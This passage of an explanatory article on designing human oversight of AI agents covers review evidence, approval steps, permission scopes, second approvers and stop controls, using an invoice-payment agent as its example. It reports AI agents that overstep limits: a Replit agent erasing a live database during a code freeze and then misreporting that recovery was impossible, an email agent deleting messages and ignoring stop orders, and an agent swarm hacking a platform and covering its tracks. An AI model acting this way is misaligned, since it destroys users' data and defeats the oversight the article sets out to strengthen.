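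The researchers suspect that green ticks beside the requirements contributed to the false confidence. They had written the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's log, so any requirement the log wrongly recorded as met got a tick. The new display had a better layout but still relied on the agent's own account of which requirements it had met.

### Checks that could not have found the fault

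People can also have everything they need to find an error and still test for the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two it had a fault that made the automatic tests fail, and in the last two it had a silent fault, which those tests did not detect. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

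Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did at least one check beyond the required tests, so laziness was not the main problem. But in 23 cases the extra checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, participants tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. Only 35 cases produced evidence that could have revealed the fault, and in five of those the participant didn't realise what it meant.

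One task closely resembled the invoice agent's work. The code had to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this fault, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero. Participants fixed this fault, the easiest, 75% of the time, compared with 8% for the hardest.

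Participants' confidence did not reliably show whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent fault remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. One explained that when the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to that last figure, so it is only suggestive.

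Screens that report passed tests should therefore state what those tests covered. For the $9,200 payment, "amount matches order; account number not checked" would be far more useful than "all checks passed". Dissanayake and colleagues propose something similar but haven't tested it. Labels like these might help most where the reviewer doesn't know enough to invent a good test. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

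### Choices the user never saw

Someone or something has to fill in the rows for assumptions and unchecked items. In a long task, the important choice may be a single line in a log that nobody will read in full. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can find such choices and point them out to the user in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 programming examples.

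For the first set, the researchers deleted requirements from a task description, and the model had to identify what the code did that the description no longer specified. For the second, they made five changes to a program's behaviour that its existing tests did not detect. One such change would give credit for answers similar to the right one when the documentation requires an exact match, which alters what a score means. For the third, they cut off real coding-agent sessions just before the user objected to a choice the agent had made, and the model had to identify that choice. In one example, the agent deletes saved data that the user wanted to keep while it is cleaning up.

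None of the eight models did this reliably. In the real sessions, the best two cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 61% of cases. Both used the researchers' tool, which sorts the log into requests, actions and responses and links each to its source. Without the tool, the best result was 55%. Longer logs were harder. Without the tool, three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of the sessions and 42% on the longest third.

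These scores may overstate how well the models did, since one correct piece of evidence was enough for a hit. The real sessions also contain only choices that a user noticed and disliked, so they can't measure how well models find the choices users would otherwise never notice, which are the ones a screen most needs to show.

Sun and colleagues also connected their tool to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one, Codex's tests of an outside service had passed because Codex reused saved responses and never contacted the service. Codex told the user this only when it had the tool. But the study did not measure whether people make better decisions with such disclosures. A model that misses four choices in ten will also omit some assumptions, so a blank "assumptions" row is weak evidence that the agent assumed nothing.

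### Where the time goes

A reviewer with the right evidence still needs time to use it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, concludes that intervention is meaningful only when users can act before small divergences become serious failures.

Suppose the reviewer spends the first 30 seconds of the three-minute payment review recalling who the supplier is and what the company ordered, the next two minutes inspecting the evidence, and the last 30 seconds deciding. Reviewing one supplier's invoices together would save some of the time spent regaining context. Links to the source documents would shorten the inspection, and a standing rule for changed bank details would make some decisions almost immediate.

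The time a reviewer needs to regain context is easy to overlook because it depends on what they were doing before. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees scrolled through YouTube while Codex was running. A participant in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said that after missing the moment, "it's hard for me to go back."

Reviewing larger pieces of work can take hours. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports that, for one set of tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, experts take an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. If a person reviews every output, even an AI that finishes instantly can make such work at most 3.7 times as fast.

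*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the limit on a team of reviewers as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' total time. For all 500 payments, V × L comes to 25 hours a day. If a person can do six hours of careful review in a day, the company needs five reviewers. If it has only one, that person has 43 seconds per payment.

Managers may not notice that they have passed the limit, because they count the errors that reviewers catch. At present the company's reviewers catch an average of 2.5 wrong payments a day and miss 2.5. Suppose the number of payments doubles, the staff stays the same and the detection rate drops to a quarter. The reviewers still catch 2.5 errors a day, but now they miss 7.5. (Payments that nobody has time to look at have a different problem, that of the queue, which depends on what the system does when no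 answer comes.)

### Review in seconds

The best-known case of hurried review is that of the American health insurer Cigna, reported by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in March 2023. A system checked whether the test or procedure on a claim was on a list of those acceptable for the diagnosis. If it was not, a company doctor signed the denial, often in a batch and without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took 10 seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

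At that rate, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. Three minutes each would have taken 15,000.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. That July, Cigna (2023) described the process as a way to speed up payments to clinicians for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a separate list of facts, Cigna said that 94% of claims in the process were paid automatically, and that the process only matched codes and involved no "algorithms, artificial intelligence, or machine learning". Even if the process used no AI, the case is still relevant to AI workflows, because the doctor's signature implied a medical judgement that, according to former employees, nobody had made.

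Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of their case proceed, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The court dismissed the case on 13 August 2026, a day after the two sides filed a joint stipulation, according to Georgetown Law's *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corporation et al*.

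Managers can also push a careful reviewer to hurry. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, who reviewed cases for Cigna for nearly 15 years. Day found mistakes in files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong name or the wrong body part. In one case, a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation, but the file named the mother as the patient. By Day's account, her bosses told her to work faster. Cigna tracked how many minutes its doctors spent on their decisions, and a measure like that doesn't account for the value of the mistakes a reviewer finds in that time.

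*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) describes rules for a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. If a recruiter sees an AI system's score before or during a hiring decision, the rules presume that the score influenced the decision. Staney, who writes a newsletter about hiring, says an employer that wants to rebut this presumption will need evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time they had and whether they could disagree with the score.

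### How detection rises with time

Evidence on people suggests that extra time helps, but not always. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average. This evidence is useful because promotion changes the time examiners are given, rather than the time they choose to take.

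Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the difference is repair time, since only people who had noticed a fault went on to fix it. People who already suspected a problem may also have kept looking for longer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found almost no difference in their third study, which asked people to finish within five minutes. Participants spent 271 seconds on the errors they caught and 252 on those they missed with the standard display, compared with 230 and 234 with the new display.

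Lijo tested AI reviewers more directly by giving a Claude model one-page financial briefs with nine figures each and a fixed number of lookups in the original company filings. The model caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and 100% with nine, which was enough to check every figure. The first lookup made the most difference. In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs had an error, but Lijo told the model that only 3% did. It then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs. When the model was given the true rate, no wrong figures survived. These results may not carry over to people, who get tired and can't be relied on to check every figure.

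Lijo also uses a formula from search theory, developed for finding hidden targets, in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each extra minute finds less than the one before. If q is the share of work with an error, and a missed error costs c minutes and a repair R minutes, the best checking time is

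V = κ · ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

If q is below q†, checking isn't worth the time. Above q†, a reviewer who checks for the ideal time lets errors through at the rate q†, so a better AI saves review time but leaves just as many errors in the finished work. To reduce those errors, a company has to make them quicker to find, which a good screen is meant to do.

If the formula held for the company's reviewers, who catch half the errors in the two and a half minutes after regaining context, κ would be about 3.6 minutes. A minute of their time costs $1 and a missed error costs $4,000, so the best checking time would be almost nine minutes per payment if repairs cost little. That is at best an upper limit, because the formula assumes that attention never fades.

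The formula can also help a company with only one reviewer, who has six hours a day. If that person looks at all 500 payments, regaining context takes 30 of the 43 seconds available for each. In the remaining 13 seconds, they would catch about 6% of the errors, or one every three days or so. If they instead spent three minutes on each of 120 randomly chosen payments, they would catch about twice as many errors.

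## How should an approval step work?

Things can change between approval and action. After a reviewer approves a payment, for example, the agent can revise it, a colleague can pay the same invoice by hand, or the program can crash and restart. An approval step has to ensure that the payment sent is the one the reviewer approved, and that it is sent only once.

### One payment from proposal to receipt

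Suppose the invoice agent still proposes to pay Northfield Packaging $9,200, and someone has now found the missing delivery note and confirmed the new account by phone. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on controlling what agents can do, describes a sequence that would suit this payment.

The agent first drafts the payment but cannot send it. Software checks that the draft is complete, that the supplier and invoice exist, and that company policy allows the agent to propose such a payment. Keeping the bank credentials from the agent matters most. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, erased a live database during a "code freeze", despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Only those instructions enforced the freeze, and the agent's credentials still worked on the live system.

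The software then freezes the proposal by computing a digest, a short code derived from the exact amount, account, invoice and date. Changing one digit produces a different digest. Without this step, the agent might reread the invoice after approval, add a delivery charge and send $9,800 under an approval for $9,200. The software also saves the state of the job so a restart doesn't lose the request.

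Next, a person answers the request. The software confirms who they are and that they may release this sum, because otherwise anyone who can reach the approval page could release it. The software stores the approval with the digest, the approver's name, an expiry time and a single-use code. In the lecture's example, the approval expires after 15 minutes. An example in the documentation of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, limits the wait for an answer instead, giving a manager seven days to respond to an expense request. A request can wait for days if somebody looks at current facts when answering it, but an unused approval becomes less reliable as those facts change.

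Just before paying, the software checks again that the digest is the same and that nobody has already paid the invoice or changed the supplier's account. For example, if a colleague paid Northfield at 10:30, an approval from 10:20 is for money the company no longer owes. If anything has changed, UT Austin's rule is to stop and prepare a new proposal, which needs a new approval.

The payment must then run only once. The single-use code stops anyone from reusing the approval, but if the program crashes after the bank accepts the payment and before the software records it, a retry could still pay Northfield twice. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, recommends actions that are safe to repeat, or an outside system that discards duplicates. The company could give each payment a unique reference and use a bank service that refuses to process the same reference twice.

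Finally, the software records who approved what, the bank's transaction number and what the bank's own records show. The agent's report is not enough, because it can be wrong. After the Replit agent erased the database, it told its user that recovery was impossible, but restoring the data worked.

### Answers besides yes and no

A reviewer who sees $8,400 on the screen and $4,800 on the invoice should be able to correct the figure. The edited payment is a new proposal, so it needs a new digest and must go through the automated checks again, especially since only the editor has seen the new amount. LangChain advises keeping edits small, because a large one can make the model reconsider its approach and run the tool again. If a reviewer halved a payment, for instance, the agent might try to pay the rest.

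LangChain's ready-made approval step gives the reviewer four options: approve, edit, reject and respond. "Respond" is for answering the agent's questions, and using it to refuse an action is dangerous because the model receives the reply as a successful result. If a reviewer responded "not yet" to a payment request, the agent could proceed as if it had paid and might notify the supplier.

That list lacks two useful answers, which a company would have to build itself. One is a request for evidence, which would keep the payment pending while the agent or a colleague finds, say, the delivery note for eight crates. Without this option, a reviewer who is unsure has to approve or reject the payment anyway. The other is to pass the request to someone else. The software should name the new reviewer, check their authority and keep the first reviewer's notes. It should also keep the request assigned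 to the first reviewer until the second accepts it, because otherwise each may assume the other is handling it.

A rejection should include a reason, because agents often look for another route after being refused. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an interview with a developer who had refused several requests from Codex. The agent eventually stopped asking but carried on working, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. The paper recommends letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach.

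For the invoice agent, "rejected" could mean that the amount or the account is wrong, or that the company shouldn't pay Northfield at all. An agent that guesses might split the payment in two and try again. A clearer rejection would be "Do not pay this invoice by any route until purchasing confirms delivery." But that is still only an instruction to a model, like the code freeze, so the payment software should also block the invoice.

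### Pausing and resuming in two toolkits

Few developers write all of this from scratch. LangChain's agent framework LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK both let an agent stop, wait for a person and continue later, possibly on another machine. The table is based on LangChain's documentation and OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*.

| | LangGraph | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the job | A component called a checkpointer saves its state under an ID | The application turns its state into text and stores it |
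| Resuming | Restarts the step that contained the pause | Continues from the point of interruption |
| Reviewer's answers | Approve, edit, reject or respond, with the ready-made approval step | Approve or reject, with an optional message to the model |
| Several requests at once | The reviewer answers one list in order, or each request separately | The reviewer can answer some and leave the rest pending |
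| Advice for long waits | Read outside facts again before acting | Record which version of the agent made the request |

The way LangGraph resumes a paused step can cause double payments. Suppose a single step pauses for a reviewer's answer about invoice A, pays it, then does the same for invoice B. When the reviewer answers the second question, LangGraph runs the step again from the top. It reuses the saved answer about A but pays A again. LangChain advises putting actions after the pause and, where possible, in separate steps. A developer on its forum, in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, complained that splitting steps in two "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime".

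LangChain also documents a case in which the software ignores a rejection. A developer can write a condition that decides which actions need approval, and the software checks it again when it resumes. If the condition no longer holds, the action runs whatever the reviewer answered. For example, a rule might require approval for any payment to an account that changed in the last 24 hours. If the agent asks 23 hours after the change and the reviewer rejects the payment two hours later, the payment still goes through because the change is now 25 hours old.

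Another documented fault occurs when a reviewer answers several requests together and one answer is invalid. The approved actions can run while the screen still shows them as pending, so if the reviewer answers them again, they run twice.

OpenAI's toolkit avoids the restart, but the invoice may have been paid in the meantime. A company using either toolkit has to write its own check for that. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that automated checks on input run only for the first agent in a chain. If one agent reads invoices and a second one pays them, an input check never examines the payment. OpenAI recommends putting the check beside the tool that carries out the action, which in this example is the payment tool.

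### How much one approval covers

An approval can cover one action or many. In OpenAI's toolkit, it covers a single tool call by default, according to the Python version of *Human-in-the-loop*. If the reviewer chooses "always approve", it covers every call to the same tool for the rest of the run. When the tool is "send payment", a reviewer who chooses this for a $60 stationery bill may also be approving a $9,200 transfer later that day.

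| Scope | Instance in the payments example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Once | This $9,200 to this account | Requests pile up |
| Session | Any payment until today's run ends | An unexpected invoice arrives in the afternoon |
| Kind of action | Payments under $500 to accounts the company has paid before | The rule outlives the reason for it |
| Batch | These 40 payments | One wrong payment hides among 39 right ones |
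| Plan | "Pay every invoice that matches its order" | The agent meets a case that the plan didn't foresee |

The third row describes a standing permission, which approves future actions of a given kind. It is reasonable because it excludes new accounts and stays below about $680, the point at which review starts to save more than it costs. A daily limit would make it safer, since an agent could otherwise send a hundred payments of $499.

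When a batch of 40 payments shares one digest, a change to any payment after approval cancels all 40 approvals. Giving each payment its own digest lets the software hold back the changed one and send the other 39, which is usually better unless the reviewer was approving the total. By default, LangChain matches answers to requests by their order, so a screen that sorts payments by size could attach a rejection to the wrong supplier. LangChain now recommends separate requests for new agents. Either way, a batch mainly saves clicks, since reviewing 40 payments at three minutes each still takes two hours.

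Session approvals and standing permissions should be easy to find and withdraw, but often they aren't. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found no way within the app to withdraw folder access from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it when reopened. Of the 21 research proposals and systems they surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

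Michael and Roesner also found that a setting's label may not match its behavior. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though its permission was set to "Needs approval", apparently because a model had classified the user's request as implied consent. Such products change often, so these faults may no longer exist.

### How people use standing permissions

People often avoid repeated approval requests by writing very broad rules. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) as of June 2026. The company gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for rules that allow programs such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Even a rule that allows only Python allows almost everything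 in practice, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere.

Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. These figures are from before auto mode became the default. While auto mode is on, it suspends the broadest allow rules, so its automated check still examines the commands those rules would have let through.

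People outside the software industry may have the opposite habit. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to allow or refuse every action, and another decided only the cases that an AI model referred to them. The third group began by setting rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

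The group with rules blocked 40% of the seven excessive actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action themselves and 54% for those with the AI model. The rules rarely caused these failures, since participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" and personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but once setup time was included, the saving in total time was too small to be reliable.

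It isn't clear why people with rules were more lenient. The strictest participants chose "never" for some categories, which left more permissive people answering the requests, but that can't explain why the group let more through overall. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan assigned later recruits only to the group with rules, so assignment wasn't fully random, and the gap with the AI-assisted group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Some participants may also have just wanted the lounge pass.

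In a study that appeared in October 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports from volunteers, and people tend to overstate how careful they are; in Anthropic's experiment, most of the paid testers missed the dangerous command.

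Their stated limits were firmer. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and over 80% were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment or had clearly limited access. But 61.7% would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of the computer. Most (69.2%) were less likely to allow deletion, but only 23.4% ruled it out. Some relied on backups to recover from mistakes, and the researchers suggest that requests should show whether an action can be undone.

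A permission can be too broad for the task even when the agent obeys it. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. Of the survey respondents, 56.1% wanted finer controls and 57.9% wanted lasting records of what the agent had done.

Software that could predict what a person would allow might not need to ask. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues collected decisions about sharing data from 205 people and trained a system that predicted them with 85.1% accuracy, which means it got about one in seven wrong. Their participants were answering questions designed to reveal their preferences, but in daily use, as Salerno and colleagues argue, repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. One of their interviewees had worried about permissions at first,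 but after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". A system trained on such approvals would learn to allow requests that the person had approved without reading.

### When a second approver helps

If two reviewers each catch half of the wrong payments and their mistakes are unrelated, a quarter of the wrong payments get past both. The second review then saves an average of about $10 per payment the first reviewer approved, and costs about $3.40. But it is worth its cost only if the second reviewer catches at least 17% of the errors the first one missed.

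Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research, cites observations in which nurses carried out over 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most, the first nurse's words or actions influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* found that on children's wards, the second check had become a way to get the required signature. Nurses were short of time and colleagues, and often knew the patient and the medicine well. One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A clerk who pays the same supplier every month could easily think the same way.

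Two people can also each check less when they know the other is checking. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes experiments in which people checked automated decisions in a chemical plant. Each person checked less in a pair than alone, and in one experiment the two together checked no more decisions than a single person did. If working in a pair reduced the share of errors each of the company's reviewers caught from 50% to 29%, the two together would catch no more than one reviewer working alone but would cost twice as much.

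The nursing review recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order before seeing the first nurse's check, so that the two checks are independent. The second payment approver could likewise start from the purchase order without seeing the first approver's answer. A good forgery could still fool both approvers if they look at the same invoice, so one approver should use other evidence, such as a call to the supplier.

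A second approver can also prevent fraud, because a clerk who colludes with a supplier can't release a payment alone. That protection is lost if the second approver signs everything without checking it. UT Austin's lecture reserves two-person approval for irreversible or destructive actions, apart from emergency access. Two reviews of all 500 payments would cost $3,000 a day, so the company might likewise require a second approver only for large payments to new accounts.

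## How can a person stop, override or redirect a running system?

An approval step deals with one action before it happens. Once an agent is working through a batch, the operator also needs controls over the run itself, and these are easy to confuse. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses a self-parking car to distinguish several of them. If a group of small children approaches, the driver can pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, the driver can take over the steering, or can redirect the car by making it turn sooner this time while leaving it in charge.

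### What each control should leave behind

| Control | State it must leave behind |
|---|---|
| Pause (holding the run for a while) | Saved work, an intact queue and no new actions |
| Stop | Nothing that can still act, and a list of what is done, undone and uncertain |
| Override | A record that a person decided, which the agent cannot reverse |
| Takeover (doing the work by hand for a time) | One party in control, and an agent that looks again before it resumes |
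| Redirection | One current instruction everywhere, and queued work that fits it |
| Undo | Records that match the outside world, and a list of what nobody could reverse |

Conditions can change during a pause, even though it looks like the mildest of these options. If the operator pauses the invoice agent for an hour, approvals that last 15 minutes will expire, and a colleague may pay some of the invoices by hand. The software therefore has to repeat its checks before the agent continues.

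An override must still hold when the agent next processes the same records. Suppose the agent marks an invoice as a duplicate and a clerk pays it anyway. Unless the record shows that a person chose to pay it, the agent may treat the payment as an error and ask the bank to cancel it.

A takeover involves two handovers, one to the person and one back to the agent, and the second is easy to forget. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, note that an agent's knowledge of the software it operates may be out of date, because windows and permissions change while it works. The same problem arises when an agent sits idle while a person works. If a clerk pays two invoices and hands back control, the agent must reread the list of unpaid invoices.

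Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web-browsing agent, offers several of these controls. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the user can edit the plan before it starts, take over the live browser, message the agent, and approve or refuse irreversible actions. Someone buying museum tickets could tell it to prefer the museums' own websites, click through a page where it gets stuck, and approve the payment. But the user has to find the problem first, so a takeover button is little help to someone who isn't watching. Eight of the 12 people in the researchers' first study wanted to do something else while the agent ran, largely because it was slow.

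Herrmann calls a system "intervenable" if it supports the whole range of useful interventions, which takes more than a set of buttons. The interface should show people the part of the process that concerns them and show or suggest what they can do about it. They should be able to start, finish, cancel and sometimes revise an intervention quickly. They also need to know why the system is going wrong. For example, a car that doesn't react to a tree may lack the right sensor or just have a dirty camera.

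In this scheme an intervention is always temporary. An emergency stop ends the process, but after an intervention the system resumes its work without anyone having to switch it back. Herrmann also expects interventions to be rare, and says that if people have to step in routinely, it would be better to reconfigure or replace the system. The argument draws on earlier literature and worked examples rather than experiments, but routine intervention is still a useful warning sign for a company. For example, if an operator redirects the invoice agent every morning, that correction belongs in the agent's settings.

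### Stopping distance

A car keeps moving between the moment the driver sees an obstacle and the moment it stands still. An agent keeps acting in the same way, and the number of extra actions is

stopping distance = action rate × total delay

Suppose the company sends the day's 500 payments as a single batch, one every 4 seconds, which takes about 33 minutes. Partway through, a fault starts putting the wrong account number on every payment. The operator takes 45 seconds to notice, 15 to decide and 8 to deliver the command, or 68 seconds in all. The agent sends 17 more payments in that time. If each costs the usual $4,000, the loss is $68,000, or $1,000 for each second of delay.

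Most of this delay is the time taken to notice the problem, so a faster stop button would help little. A command that arrived instantly would prevent two payments, while an alarm that cut the time to notice from 45 seconds to 10 would prevent about nine. Sending one payment a minute would reduce the number sent before the system stops to about one, but the batch would then take more than eight hours. The rate also has to include every agent at work, since five of them running at the original speed would send 85 payments in 68 seconds.

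An easier remedy is to hold each payment in an outgoing queue for two minutes before it goes to the bank. If the operator freezes the queue after 68 seconds, all 17 payments are still in it. This works only if the operator can see the fault in the queue, because by the time an unpaid supplier complains, the payments will have long since gone to the bank.

The formula also depends on the agent acting in small steps. Chen and colleagues point out that a high-level command can combine many small operations, which is efficient but makes each mistake more serious. If the invoice agent uploads a single file of 200 payments, a stop one second later may prevent none of the payments.

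### From the command to a confirmed halt

To stop an agent that makes payments, the software should first cut off its access to the bank. If every payment has to pass through one payment tool, that tool can check a "stopped" setting before each payment and block any more from being sent. The agent may still be running, but it can no longer spend money. Killing the agent's program is cruder and can leave a payment that the bank has accepted but the company has not recorded.

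The stop command can't recall payments that have already been sent. If the bank takes ten seconds to confirm each one, two or three of the 17 will still be unconfirmed when the tool closes. The software should list these as uncertain and check each one with the bank by its reference number. If it marked them as unpaid, someone might pay them again, and if it marked them as paid, a supplier might never get the money.

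The main agent may have handed part of the batch to three helper agents, each with its own copy of the task, and they can keep working after the main agent has stopped. If they all pay through the same tool, closing that tool stops them too. If each has its own login to the bank, the operator has to cut off every one, and may not know how many there are.

Scheduled jobs can restart halted work hours later. Many systems retry failed work automatically, and a nightly job that looks for unfinished payments would find 200 of them in a halted batch and send them. Monitoring software may also restart any program that appears to have crashed. The "stopped" setting therefore has to be stored outside the agent, survive a restart and stay in force until a person clears it. Rehearsing a stop is a good way to find forgotten jobs.

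The operator's screen should read "stopping" until the helpers have shut down, the scheduled jobs are off and the bank's own records show no new payments. It should then change to "stopped". The agent's statement that it has stopped is weaker evidence than these checks, for the same reason that its summary of an invoice is weaker evidence than the invoice itself.

The company also has to decide who may use the button. A needless stop delays some payments by perhaps half an hour, while each second of delay in making a necessary stop costs $1,000 in this example. So it makes sense to let anyone in the accounts department stop the batch but only a manager restart it.

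### Why the model's cooperation is not enough

Typing "stop" into a chat is a request for the model to halt. It works only if the model receives the message, which may not happen until the current step ends, and then acts on it. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a case in which this failed. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to a real email account. Yue told it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but to take no action until told to.

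The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but the real inbox was much bigger. The agent appears to have lost the rule about waiting when it condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory, and it began deleting messages. Yue told it to stop, but it carried on. Yue couldn't halt it from a phone and, in a post on X, described having to "RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb". When asked about the rule afterwards, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it".

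This account relies on Yue's own posts and doesn't explain why the agent ignored the order to stop, but the remedy doesn't depend on the reason. If the email tool had refused to delete anything without a recorded approval, losing the instruction would have done no harm. A stop control on the phone that cut the agent's access to the mailbox would have worked however the model interpreted Yue's messages, and Yue would not have lost time running to the computer.

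Yue's agent failed unusually publicly, but agents often exceed their instructions. SmarterArticles also cites an October 2026 paper by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of thousands of test runs. That figure doesn't measure how agents respond to stop commands, but a typed "stop" is also an instruction and reaches the model by the same route as the ones agents overstep.

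Companies can also train models to accept being stopped. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models on 14 September 2026. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the code would require models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to treat any breach of the code as a failure. A model that finished its task by ignoring a stop command would therefore have failed, however well it did the work. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) adds that models may not expand their own goals, and that any helper agents they use must work under limits at least as strict and honour shutdown too.

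Microsoft took comments on the draft for six weeks and plans to use the final version to guide development from 2027, so nobody yet knows how well models trained on it will comply. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters the matter was urgent because in July a swarm of roughly 700 OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had at times tried to cover their tracks. Such training is useful because a cooperative model shuts down tidily and tells the operator what it left unfinished. But a control that relies on the model's good behaviour is weakest when the model is not behaving as its makers intended, which is when a company most needs to stop it.

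### Changing the goal halfway through

People redirect agents even when nothing has broken. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed that participants' idea of a correct result changed as the agent worked, and some participants revised the plan after the agent had given a final answer.

Suppose the invoice agent has made 250 of its 500 payments when the operator types "only pay invoices from this month". If the software just adds this message to the conversation, the model has to reconcile it with the original instruction, "pay every invoice that matches its order". Helper agents that received the original instruction at the start may never see the new one. Payments already in the outgoing queue will still go out.

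The operator should pause the batch before changing anything. Otherwise, 30 more payments would go through while the operator spends a minute typing and another reading the agent's reply. The software can then withdraw the old instruction, give the new one a version number and send it to every helper. If the payment tool rejects any payment drafted under the old version, it will also block payments from a helper that missed the message. The software must also recheck the payments already in the queue, because they passed under a rule that no longer applies.

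The sentence itself is still ambiguous. An invoice "from this month" could be one dated in June, received in June or due in June. The operator might want the older invoices held for a week or refused altogether, and has said nothing about the older ones that the agent paid this morning. To settle these points, the agent should restate its plan before it resumes:

> Of the 250 payments left, 205 are for invoices dated 1 to 12 June, and I will send those. I will hold the other 45 until someone decides about them. I have already paid 40 invoices dated before June and will leave those payments alone. This rule covers today's batch only.

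The counts make a misunderstanding easy to spot. An operator who expects about 200 June invoices can agree to this plan quickly, but would question a plan to send 31. The last line reflects Herrmann's point that a temporary change should end by itself. If the change stayed in force, "this month" would mean July from 1 July, and the agent would stop paying any June invoices still open.

Yue's agent could recite a rule it had just broken, so a good restatement shows that the model has understood an instruction, not that it will follow it. The payment tool should therefore also enforce the new limit by refusing any invoice dated before 1 June. Software can't check an instruction like "Be more careful with new suppliers", which has no date or amount, so the operator would have to turn it into something like "hold every first payment to a new supplier" or keep watching the agent.

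### How often people interrupt

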